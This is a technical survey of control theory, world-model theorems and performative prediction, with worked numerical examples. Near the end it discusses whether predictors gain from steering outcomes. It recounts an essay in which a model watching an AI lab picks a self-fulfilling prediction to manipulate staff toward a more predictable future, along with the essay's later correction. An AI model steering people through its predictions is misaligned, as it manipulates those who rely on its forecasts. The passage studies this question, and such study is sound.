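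The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" in 1960–61 for problems in which actions both regulate a system and reveal information about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) contrasts this with adaptive control, which uses only past observations. A dual controller also accounts for future observations. *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control* (2024) equates this duality with the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in reinforcement learning.

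The owner of the broken machine might face such a problem. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 10% chance that repair raises the chance of recovery to 0.8, and a 90% chance that it does nothing. The expected chance of recovery with repair is 0.17. An owner who treated 0.17 as the true chance would expect an average reward of 0.19 from repairing and 0.33 from waiting, so they would never repair the machine and never find out whether repair works. Ten trial repairs would subtract 5 points from the reward and almost certainly show whether it does, since the owner would expect eight recoveries if repair works and one if it does not. If repair works, the owner gains about 367 points over the next 1,000 steps, so the trial is worthwhile even at a 10% chance.

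An experimenter had decided in advance to learn about the regulated machine's response and supplied the random signal that identified it. An ideal dual controller itself calculates the value of an experiment. This calculation is rarely feasible, so engineers use approximations. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) describes one approach, applying a probing input first and then designing a stable controller from the data. Recent methods of this kind aim the probing at the uncertainties most useful to reduce, and they perform better than common methods that explore at random.

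### How much information control requires

Measuring a system reduces uncertainty only for those who know the result. Someone who reads a thermometer learns the temperature of a room, but the temperature is just as uncertain to everyone else. A heater that keeps the room near 20 degrees makes the temperature more predictable even to people who never see a reading. Touchette and Lloyd make this distinction in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and calculate how much the information gained by measurement can help control reduce uncertainty.

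They measure uncertainty by entropy, in bits. Let X be the state of a system and C the controller's choice of action. Open-loop control chooses the action without regard to the state, whereas closed-loop control can use a measurement. If ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy in one step, then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C),

where ΔH(open) is the largest reduction that open-loop control can achieve and I(X; C) is the information that the controller's choice carries about the state. Each bit of information can therefore remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

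Given the controller's choice, the remaining uncertainty about the state is H(X) − I(X; C) on average. Each choice is a fixed action, which can remove at most ΔH(open) more. An observer who does not know the choice is at least as uncertain as one who does. Knowing the choice may change the distribution of states, so ΔH(open) must be the maximum over all starting distributions. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* states this explicitly.

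Touchette and Lloyd illustrate the bound with a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can flip it or leave it alone. If both values are equally likely, flipping without knowing the value doesn't reduce the uncertainty. A controller that knows the value can flip every 1 to 0 and remove the full bit of uncertainty. A sensor that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits of information about the value. Flipping whenever it reads 1 leaves the system at 0 with probability 0.9, which reduces the uncertainty by the same 0.53 bits.

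In chaotic systems, small differences grow. If uncertainty about the position doubles at every step under every available action, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to keep the system within a fixed interval. In the machine with coefficient 1.2, deviations grow by 20% a step, so the minimum is log₂ 1.2, or about 0.26 bits per step.

The bound applies to a single step. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the multi-step version is very weak because it omits correlations between earlier measurements and the current action. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since a room that is always at 5 degrees has no uncertainty in its temperature but is too cold. Some control needs no information. If the controller in the example could set the system to 0, it would remove the whole bit of uncertainty without measuring anything.

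### Must a good regulator be a model?

In 1970, Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. Their theorem is much narrower than the title, which implies that every successful controller contains something like a predictor.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state, the regulator makes a response, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the entropy of the outcome. If its responses to one state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, always producing whichever of the two is more common overall would lower the entropy. The best regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but only one is needed, so the simplest optimal regulator has one response for each state. Conant and Ashby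 call this mapping from states to responses a model of the system. According to the theorem as stated in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), such a regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a simplified copy.

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and their "model" need not contain any information about the system. If one response is best in every state, for example, the simplest optimal regulator always gives that response.

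The theorem also omits feedback from the controlled variable. Its regulator responds directly to the disturbance, like the house owner who measures the outside temperature each morning. A thermostat responds to the room temperature, which it controls. One could treat the last room temperature as part of the state at the next step, but the mapping would then only link a reading to a heater setting and need not represent the weather or the walls.

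In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, a result in control theory about feedback controllers. Suppose y(t+1) = 0.5·y(t) + u(t) + d, where d is a constant disturbance that the controller cannot measure, and the aim is to keep y at 0. The rule u(t) = −0.3·y(t) leaves a permanent error of 1.25d. The rule u(t) = u(t−1) − 0.3·y(t) keeps adjusting the input until y is 0 and the input equals −d. This second rule works for any constant d, even if the coefficient 0.5 is slightly wrong.

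The second rule's memory stays constant when there is no error, matching the constant disturbance. To cancel a daily temperature cycle as robustly, a controller would need a part that can produce a daily cycle. Under certain technical assumptions, the principle thus requires a copy of the law that generates the disturbance, but not a model of everything the controller affects.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers every successful regulator by changing what counts as a model. They consider deterministic systems in discrete time. An observer chooses a "good set" of combined states of the agent and its environment. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of states that the combined system never leaves once it enters. When the agent is in a given internal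 state, the observer can then attribute to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that internal state in the group. They prove that these beliefs always change consistently with the agent's actions and sensor readings.

For example, suppose a room's temperature rises by 1 degree per step when the heater is on and falls by 1 degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches to "off" if the new temperature is at least 20 degrees and to "on" otherwise. The good set contains all temperatures from 19 to 25. If the thermostat starts "on" at 19 degrees, it alternates between "on" at 19 and "off" at 20. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 degrees and "off" as the belief that it is at 20.

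But the observer could also choose a larger group of states, with "on" at any temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" at any from 20 to 25. The system never leaves this group either, but the same thermostat then has much vaguer beliefs. Virgo and colleagues accept this consequence and think the model belongs as much to the observer as to the system.

The model can also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the theorem attributes a single, unchanging belief to it. The theorem applies to all regulators because it requires so little of them. Conant and Ashby concluded that designing a regulator should begin with building a model, but Virgo and colleagues do not think their own theorem supports this advice.

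### World models in general agents

We can draw stronger conclusions about systems that succeed at many tasks than about a thermostat, which has only one. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider a decision-maker that must keep choosing well after known changes to its surroundings. They prove that, in almost all such tasks, optimal choices under a large enough set of changes determine the causal relations among all the variables that affect success.

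The proof works by finding the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose referring a patient to a specialist is worth 1 point if the patient is ill and −1 if not, so a clinic does best to refer when the chance of illness exceeds ½. Now suppose that, with probability p, something makes the patient ill regardless of their previous health. If the clinic knows this and starts referring patients when p passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625q = 0.5, where q is the ordinary chance of illness. We can therefore infer that q = 0.2 from the clinic's decisions alone.

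If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small. The theorem assumes decisions do not affect the environment, as in classification. It therefore covers many passive predictors but not MDPs, although Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for systems whose actions do affect their surroundings. The environment is an MDP without a reward. It has finitely many states, each of which can be reached from every other, and a fixed transition function. The agent observes the state and receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The agent's policy then determines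 an estimate of every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The estimate can be extracted by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. With the repairable machine, one goal could be that at most k of ten repair attempts succeed, and the other that more than k succeed. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If each repair succeeds with probability 0.8, an optimal agent will aim for more than seven successes when k = 7, since the chance of that is 68%. When k = 8, it will aim for at most eight, since the chance of that is 62%. The switch shows that the success rate is about 0.8.

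With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.19 for n = 11, 0.06 for n = 101 and 0.02 for n = 1,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information. For rare events, however, the bound can exceed the probability itself. If P = 0.01 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.015, so the agent may contain almost no information about such an event.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no such estimate is possible for an agent that is optimal only for goals to be reached at the next step. If this agent repairs a broken machine to get it running, its choice shows at most that repair is no less likely to work than waiting. Either probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

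They tested a simplified extraction method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that satisfy the assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that do not see the full state, and shows that choices between two sequences of subgoals are enough.

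These theorems show that the policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses a model to plan. The recovered model also differs from a forecast of the observed series. Knowing that the machine runs a third of the time would not help an agent achieve new goals, because the agent needs the response law, including the effects of actions outside its usual routine.

Even the full response law may leave out some causes. Suppose a machine's heat and vibration always rise together within a single step. An agent can pursue any goal involving them if it knows the probability of each combination. To predict what would happen if someone else cooled the machine, the agent would also need to know whether the heat causes the vibration. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

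The extraction methods work because the experimenter can choose the agent's goals or the changes to its surroundings and see how the agent responds to each. An outsider with only ordinary records of an agent's behaviour can infer less. In Bellot, Richens and Everitt's *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, such records and the assumption that the agent is competent give only bounds on how it would behave after a change in its surroundings.

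### Causal states with inputs

How much must a model of a response law remember? For a series without inputs, the answer was the causal states, which group together pasts that imply the same future. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended this idea to systems with inputs. Two histories now belong together only if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible sequence of future inputs:

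h ~ h′ exactly when P(future outputs | h, future inputs) = P(future outputs | h′, future inputs) for all future inputs.

These groups, together with the rules for moving between them, form an ε-transducer. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove that this transducer is the smallest model that can generate the system's responses using only information from the past. If the inputs don't affect the outputs, transducers reduce to hidden Markov models, the kind of model that describes the Even Process.

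Suppose the repairable machine now has two equally common faults, and a light flashes yellow or red when it breaks to show which has occurred. If left alone, the machine recovers from either fault with probability 0.1 per step. Repair raises this to 0.8 for a yellow fault but has no effect on a red one. Someone predicting the machine when it is always left alone can forget the colour, because both faults lead to the same future. They need only two causal states, running and broken, which take 0.92 bits of memory. The ε-transducer has three states, running, broken with a yellow fault and broken with a red fault, because the colour affects what repair would do. If the machine is left alone, it spends a third of its time in each, so they take log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The additional 0.67 bits don't improve predictions while the machine is left alone, but its owner needs them to decide whether to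 repair it.

Rosas and colleagues are interested in simulated environments for testing AI systems before release. Such a simulation has to respond correctly to whatever the system does, but it can omit details that don't affect the system's observations. They also find that a model can sometimes have fewer states than the ε-transducer if it is allowed to use negative numbers in place of some probabilities. Its predictions are still correct, but its internal states no longer have a clear meaning. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) studies how to divide a large transducer into smaller connected ones.

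Researchers also use transducers to describe agents, with observations as inputs and actions as outputs. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that infinitely many internal mechanisms can produce the same mapping from observations to actions, so behaviour alone does not reveal how an agent works. An agent's behaviour does set a minimum on its memory. *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies* (2025) explains that the ε-transducer has the lowest memory entropy among classical agents whose next memory state is determined by the current one and the latest input and output. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) defines a strategy's complexity by the least memory any agent needs to carry it out, and notes that quantum memory may lower this minimum.

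A transducer must specify a response to every input, but a policy may never try some inputs. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) derives a model of the environment from a model of the agent and environment together. If the policy never takes an action after a given history, the derived model returns a special "undefined" symbol for that action and for everything that follows. For the heated room with its usual thermostat, the untried actions are heating a warm room and leaving a cold one unheated.

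## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A published forecast can influence events even if nobody designed it to, unlike a controller, which engineers design to influence what it observes. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued that this made it impossible to forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone. If a forecast has enough authority and reach, people act on it, and their actions change the outcome. He thought the problem applied to social predictions in general, but not to predictions of natural events. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount his argument in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of research on such forecasts.

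### Forecasts that come true after publication

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern with a paper about prices, and Herbert Simon answered him with one about elections. They showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

Suppose a pollster announces that a candidate will win a share q of the vote, and the announcement leads to an actual share R(q). R rises with q if voters like to back a winner, and falls if they prefer to support the underdog. The announcement comes true when R(q) = q.

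Such a forecast exists if R is continuous. The difference R(q) − q cannot be negative at q = 0, because a vote share is never below 0, and it cannot be positive at q = 1, because a share is never above 1. It must therefore be zero for some q from 0 to 1. For example, if R(q) = 0.72 − 0.2q, a pollster who announces 0.7 will see a share of 0.58, but one who announces 0.6 will be exactly right. For forecasts of several quantities at once, existence follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

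The argument fails if the response to a forecast jumps. Suppose a school gives extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. For one group of students, the chance is 70% with help and 40% without it. A forecast of 50% or less brings help and makes the chance 70%, while a higher forecast leaves it at 40%, so no forecast is accurate. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence of such a jump in Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduation changes abruptly at the cut-off for help.

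The 1954 theorem also does not explain how to find a forecast that comes true, or which to publish if there are several.

### One distribution for each model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the problem into machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*. They describe the response with a distribution map, D, where D(θ) is the distribution of people's features and outcomes after someone deploys a predictive model with parameters θ. In causal terms, it is the distribution under do(θ). Each model has a different distribution, just as each heater policy in the heated room had a different process.

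This framework covers more cases than the 1954 theorem. The model makes a separate prediction for each person, as the lender's formula does, and both people's features and their outcomes may change in response to the predictions. The model may also be too simple to predict perfectly under any distribution.

Let Risk(θ, D) be the expected loss of model θ on data from distribution D. After deployment, the model's loss is Risk(θ, D(θ)), which Perdomo and colleagues call its performative risk. They define two standards for a good model:

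- θ is performatively stable if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every other model θ′.
- θ is performatively optimal if Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ′)) for every other model θ′.

A model θ is stable if it does best among all models on the data that θ produces, and optimal if it does best when each model is judged on the data it would produce itself. The two standards coincide if the model has no effect on the data.

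Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a simple identity to show that there are two ways to reduce the loss. If the current data come from an earlier model φ, then

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The first term on the right is the new model's loss on the current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss caused by the change in the data, and reducing it is steering.

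### A forecast that helps to fill a concert hall

Suppose a ticket site announces a probability q that a concert will sell out, and the announcement encourages people to buy. The true probability is then p = 0.3 + 0.5q. The site scores its forecasts by squared error, (y − q)², where y is 1 if the concert sells out and 0 if not.

Records from before the site published forecasts give a probability of 0.3. If the site announces 0.3, the true probability becomes 0.45. If the site then retrains and announces 0.45, the true probability becomes 0.525. With each retraining, the forecast gets closer to 0.6, where the announced probability equals the true one.

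The expected loss is p(1 − 2q) + q². Substituting p = 0.3 + 0.5q gives 0.3 − 0.1q, so the loss falls steadily as the announced probability rises:

| Announced probability | True probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.255 |
| 0.525 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| 0.6 (stable) | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 1 (optimal) | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The optimal forecast is that the concert is certain to sell out, even though it then fails to sell out one time in five. This forecast is miscalibrated, meaning that events do not occur as often as the forecasts imply, but it has a lower loss than the stable forecast because it makes the outcome less uncertain. The variance of the outcome falls from 0.24 at the stable forecast to 0.16, while the error in the announced probability adds only 0.04.

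The site could not discover this from the data it has at the stable forecast. On those data, announcing 1 would give a loss of 0.40, which is 0.16 worse than announcing 0.6. But announcing 1 changes the data, and this steering reduces the loss from 0.40 to 0.20. If the site started announcing 1, ordinary retraining would soon undo the change. Its next forecasts would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, and the loss would rise each time until it returned to 0.24.

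### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. They measure the response by the Wasserstein-1 distance W, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

The theorem has two further conditions. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in the model, so that it curves upwards at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must also be β-smooth in the data, so that moving a data point by one unit changes the gradient of the loss by at most β. If ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, θₛ, and the model after k rounds of retraining satisfies

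‖θₖ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵏ · ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖.

The proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Let G(θ) be the best model for the data that θ produces. The average gradient at G(φ) is zero on D(φ), because G(φ) minimises the loss there. Replacing D(φ) with D(θ) changes this gradient by at most εβ‖θ − φ‖, by sensitivity and smoothness. But strong convexity makes the gradient at least γ times the distance from the new minimum, G(θ). Therefore

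γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, each round multiplies the distance by at most that ratio. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is a single stable model and that the rounds converge to it from any starting point. In the concert example, ε is 0.5 and γ and β are both 2, so each round halves the distance from 0.6.

If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may not converge, even if a stable model exists. Suppose a navigation service announces a probability q of a traffic jam, and drivers avoid the road so strongly that the true probability becomes 1.1 − 1.2q, or the nearest value between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 is accurate. But if the service starts at 0.6 and sets each new forecast to the true probability that followed the last one, its next forecasts are 0.38, 0.644 and about 0.33. The swings grow until the forecast alternates between 0 and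 1 and is wrong every time.

Smaller corrections would solve this problem. If the service moved its forecast only a third of the way towards the latest probability, the forecast would go from 0.6 to 0.527, then 0.507, then 0.502. Perdomo and colleagues also study retraining in small gradient steps, which converges under the same condition on sensitivity. The navigation service does not meet this condition, but small steps work here because drivers react against the forecast.

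### Why a poor model can look faultless

An auditor who checked the ticket site's stable forecast against its records would find no fault with it. Concerts sell out 60% of the time, as the site predicts, and no other fixed forecast would have a lower loss on the same records. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models produce never contradict them.

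*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) explains why optimality is harder to check than stability. Testing stability requires only the data from one model, but testing optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would itself produce, which records from a single model cannot show. The site could learn more by varying its announcements slightly, as operators of live predictors can.

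The site may not have to try every forecast. After each deployment, it sees the whole distribution of outcomes and can calculate how any other forecast would have scored on it. The only uncertainty is how much the data would change if that other forecast were deployed, and sensitivity limits this change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses this to rule out models without deploying them.

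Suppose the site knows that the true probability changes by at most half as much as the announced one. It announces 0.6 and finds that concerts sell out 60% of the time, which gives a loss of 0.24. If it had announced 0.4, the true probability would have been between 0.5 and 0.7, so the loss would have been at least 0.26. The same calculation shows that every forecast below 0.55 would do worse than 0.6. Announcing 1 could have a loss anywhere between 0.20 and 0.60, so the site would have to try it to find out whether it does better.

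### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The retraining theorem does not apply to the Wisconsin schools, because their response is not continuous. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner can still find forecasts that pass demanding tests of accuracy. The result covers cases where predictions affect outcomes but do not change people's features.

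Each test is a weighting function c(x, p) of a person's features x and the forecast p. It might count only high forecasts for young applicants, for instance. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in a chosen collection,

where y is the outcome after the forecast. A predictor with a small ε has no large average error that any of these tests could reveal.

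One way to find such a predictor is to forecast outcomes for one person at a time. For each new person, the algorithm looks for a forecast at which its past errors balance out, with more weight on errors from similar people and forecasts. The guarantee holds even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome, so it also holds if the outcome responds to the forecast in an abrupt or unknown way. After n rounds, the algorithm has n prediction rules and picks one at random for each new case. The error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

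The original algorithm, by Vladimir Vovk, requires tests that vary continuously with the forecast. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) adds randomness to the forecasts so that the tests can also include sharp thresholds. It uses this version to predict which people in a professional network will form connections.

Perdomo also shows that such tests guarantee little. Suppose an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 otherwise, so no single forecast matches the event's actual probability. If a forecaster chooses at random between 0.5 and 0.5001, the event is 0.01 more likely than forecast in the first case and 0.01 less likely in the second. A continuous test gives the two forecasts almost the same weight, so the errors nearly cancel.

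The forecaster passes every such test, but its expected loss is about 0.25, the same as for predicting a fair coin and close to the highest that any fixed forecast could produce. If it announced 0, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the loss would be 0.01. A test that treated 0.5 and 0.5001 differently would detect the forecaster's errors of 0.01, but not the much larger improvement available from announcing 0.

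For binary outcomes and squared error, Perdomo proves that a predictor that passes suitable tests is performatively stable. In the concert example, the forecast of 0.6 would pass such tests, but the optimal forecast of 1 would fail them.

### Stability without a smooth response

Farina and Perdomo extend the guarantee of stability to cases where both features and outcomes respond. They use regret, a standard measure of online learning algorithms. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data, and it is sublinear if the average per round approaches zero.

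They prove that if such an algorithm runs for T rounds and the learner then chooses at random among the T models it produced, this mixture is stable to within about Regret(T)/T. The result holds however the data respond to each model. A mixture is stable if no single model could beat it on the data the mixture produces. Regret is the same comparison made on the data from the run, and the differences due to chance average out.

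For example, if the school that helps students with low forecasts retrains only on its latest results, its forecasts alternate between 70% and 40%, and its average loss is 0.315. A constant forecast of 55% would have had an average loss of 0.2475 on the same data. This difference, the average regret, stays at 0.0675 however long the school continues.

Suppose the school instead retrains on all its results so far. A forecast of 50% or less leads to a 70% graduation rate and pulls the average up, while a higher forecast leads to a 40% rate and pulls it down, so the forecast settles around 50%. About a third of forecasts are at or below 50% and two thirds are just above it, which makes the overall graduation rate 50%. The average loss approaches 0.25, and no constant forecast would have done better on these data.

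For squared error and log-loss, the gap from stability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. Farina and Perdomo contrast this with searching for a single stable model, which may not exist, as in the school example. Even when responses are smooth, finding one can be PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This means it is at least as hard as a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient general method.

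Low regret does not imply a low loss after deployment, because regret compares models on data from the models that actually ran. On the ticket site, a low-regret algorithm would still settle near 0.6 and have no regret relative to announcing 1.

### Responses with memory

The basic framework assumes that the response depends only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Perdomo and colleagues require a given model to produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. But people may take time to respond, and they may stop trusting forecasts that are often wrong.

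The ticket site's optimal forecast could become a bad one if buyers lost some trust in it. They might notice that concerts described as certain to sell out often do not. If they then responded half as strongly to the forecast, the true probability of a sellout after the site announced 1 would fall to 0.55, and the loss would rise to 0.45, above the 0.24 at the stable forecast.

A short trial can also mislead the site if the true probability responds slowly to the forecast. Suppose that each week it moves only a fifth of the way from its present value towards 0.3 + 0.5q, and that the site switches from announcing 0.6 to announcing 1. In the first week the true probability rises only to 0.64, so the weekly loss jumps from 0.24 to 0.36. The weekly loss does not fall below 0.24 until the eighth week, and the total loss since the switch does not fall below what announcing 0.6 would have given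 until the twentieth. A site that tried the new forecast for a month would conclude that it was worse.

The current probability is now a state that the forecast changes, so choosing forecasts is a Markov decision process. Like repairing the broken machine, announcing 1 increases the loss at first but reduces it later. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that without memory, the problem is closer to a slot machine with a continuous range of arms, where the expected result of a choice doesn't depend on what came before. The site also gets more information from each choice than a gambler does, because it receives the new data as well as the loss.

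Retraining can still converge when the response has memory. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), as described by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, judge a model by the distribution that would eventually arise if it stayed in use, and they prove convergence under a broader definition of sensitivity. In the slow concert example, the stable forecast is still 0.6, but if the site retrains every week on the latest probability, the gap between its forecast and 0.6 shrinks by only 10% a week instead of 50%.

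Mandal and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to reinforcement learning. In performative reinforcement learning, a policy changes the transition function as well as which states occur. For example, if a delivery company adopts a new routing policy, other drivers may change their routes, so the same turn on the same street may lead to different delays. The company can repeatedly find the best policy for the latest transition function and deploy it. Mandal and colleagues prove that this process converges to a stable policy if the transitions are not too sensitive to the policy. As with the robot's motor wear, including the other drivers' habits in the state might make the transition function fixed again.

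The earlier results depend on the lack of memory to different degrees:

| Result | Does it need a memoryless response? |
|---|---|
| Some public forecast comes true | Not for a single announcement, but the same forecast may fail next time |
| Retraining converges when ε < γ/β | Yes, though Brown and colleagues prove a version with memory |
| Sensitivity rules out untested forecasts | Yes, because old data must show how people would respond now |
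| Online forecasts pass tests of calibration | Not for the forecasts already made, but yes for reusing the learned rules |
| Low regret gives a stable mixture | Yes in the basic form, though Farina and Perdomo extend it to responses that depend on all past models |

### How far a search engine can move its users

A forecast can steer people only if it reaches them. Morgenstern recognised that a single dominant forecast would have more influence than several competing ones. Suppose only 40% of concertgoers see the ticket site's forecast, so the true probability is 0.3 + 0.2q. The stable forecast is then 0.375, with a loss of 0.2344, and the optimal forecast is 0.333, with a loss of 0.2333, so the site has almost nothing to gain from steering. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that stable and optimal models are close together when the model only weakly affects the data, provided the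 loss is strongly convex and does not change too steeply.

Outcomes may also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Suppose everyone again sees the forecast, but the band becomes more popular, raising the true probability to 0.35 + 0.5q. The stable forecast rises from 0.6 to 0.7, twice the 0.05 increase due to popularity alone. A site that ignored its own influence would overestimate how much more popular the band had become.

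Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, a measure of influence that can be applied to real platforms. It is the largest average change in users' data that a platform could cause by any action in a given set. Measuring the effect of one such action therefore gives a lower bound on the platform's performative power.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) used this method to study search engines, in response to a competition case against Google. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping-comparison service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

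The researchers could not change Google's ranking, so they built a browser extension that could rearrange the results on users' screens. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results unchanged or rearranged them, for example by swapping the first and second. More than 80 people used the extension for five months and made about 57,000 searches.

The top Google result lost an average of 42% of its clicks when it moved down one place, and more than half when it moved down two. It lost an average of 66% when the researchers moved it down and also added advertisements or shopping boxes, in searches where Google would normally show them. The effect seemed larger on Bing, but the participants made too few Bing searches for a precise estimate.

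Hardt and Mendler-Dünner repeat a thought experiment from the study to show what this could mean for a competitor. A shopping site gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, and 70% of that arrives when the site is among the top two results. They take 66% as the loss for the first result and reduce it by a fifth to allow for the second. Google could then divert about 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or 30%, of the site's search traffic.

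The experiment measured how ranking affects clicks, but not the feedback loop in the earlier news classifier example, where a model learns from clicks that its own predictions have affected.

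## When a predictor gains from steering the outcome

Krueger and colleagues use three terms for incentives that also apply to a predictor that can affect an outcome. Its incentive to steer the outcome is "present" if steering would raise its score, "revealed" if the way it learns passes that gain back to it, and "pursued" if it then steers. The ticket site's incentive to announce 1 is present but not revealed, because ordinary retraining brings the forecast back to 0.6.

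### Choosing among forecasts that come true

A public forecast may come true at more than one value. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. A high forecast leads readers to withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the true probability

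f(p) = p − (p − 0.05)(p − 0.4)(p − 0.9).

The forecast comes true at 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, where the product is zero. These are the fixed points of f. All three forecasts are calibrated, but their expected squared errors are very different:

| Announced probability | True probability | Expected squared error | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | Yes |
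| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.24 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.943 | 0.057 | No |

If the newspaper chose the fixed point with the lowest error, it would announce 0.05, which happens to suit the bank. But if the lowest and highest fixed points were 0.2 and 0.95, their errors would be 0.16 and 0.0475, so the newspaper would announce 0.95 and set off the run.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point between others never has the best score. With two outcomes, the best-scoring one is always the lowest or the highest, because extreme probabilities leave less uncertainty. Retraining also leads to a fixed point, but which one depends on the starting forecast. The newspaper's forecast would fall towards 0.05 if it started at 0.3, but rise towards 0.9 if it started at 0.5, even though 0.05 has the lower error.

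Commenters on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggested using the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for cases with at least two fixed points. A forecast that the sun will rise would not qualify, because the sun rises whatever anyone predicts.

The essay *Predictors as Agents* argues that this choice makes agency possible. It imagines a powerful model that predicts the video from a camera in an AI laboratory, where staff consult the predictions. One of them, Bob, suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him. If the model predicts that Alice will denounce him, Bob spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Either prediction would come true, and the essay claims that the model will choose the one that leads to a future it can predict more accurately.

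The author later concluded that this was wrong and added a correction. Suppose the model outputs future A with probability 70% and future B with probability 30%, and events follow its output. The data then contain A and B in the same proportions, so the model already matches them. Training can improve its predictions within each future, but does not make B more common, even if B is much easier to predict.

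A short calculation shows why. Let w be the probability of A. Under log-loss, an occurrence of A pushes w up in proportion to 1/w, and an occurrence of B pushes it down in proportion to 1/(1 − w). Since A occurs with probability w, the average push is

w · (1/w) − (1 − w) · (1/(1 − w)) = 0, for every w strictly between 0 and 1.

The share may still drift by chance, and the author expects simpler futures to end up with more weight because they are easier to learn. Steering toward a more predictable future would improve the model's score, but the model is not trained to steer because this kind of training does not feed that gain back into its updates.

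### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely honest

Announcing 0 gives the newspaper a lower error than announcing any of its fixed points. It would then understate the risk, since the true probability is 0.018.

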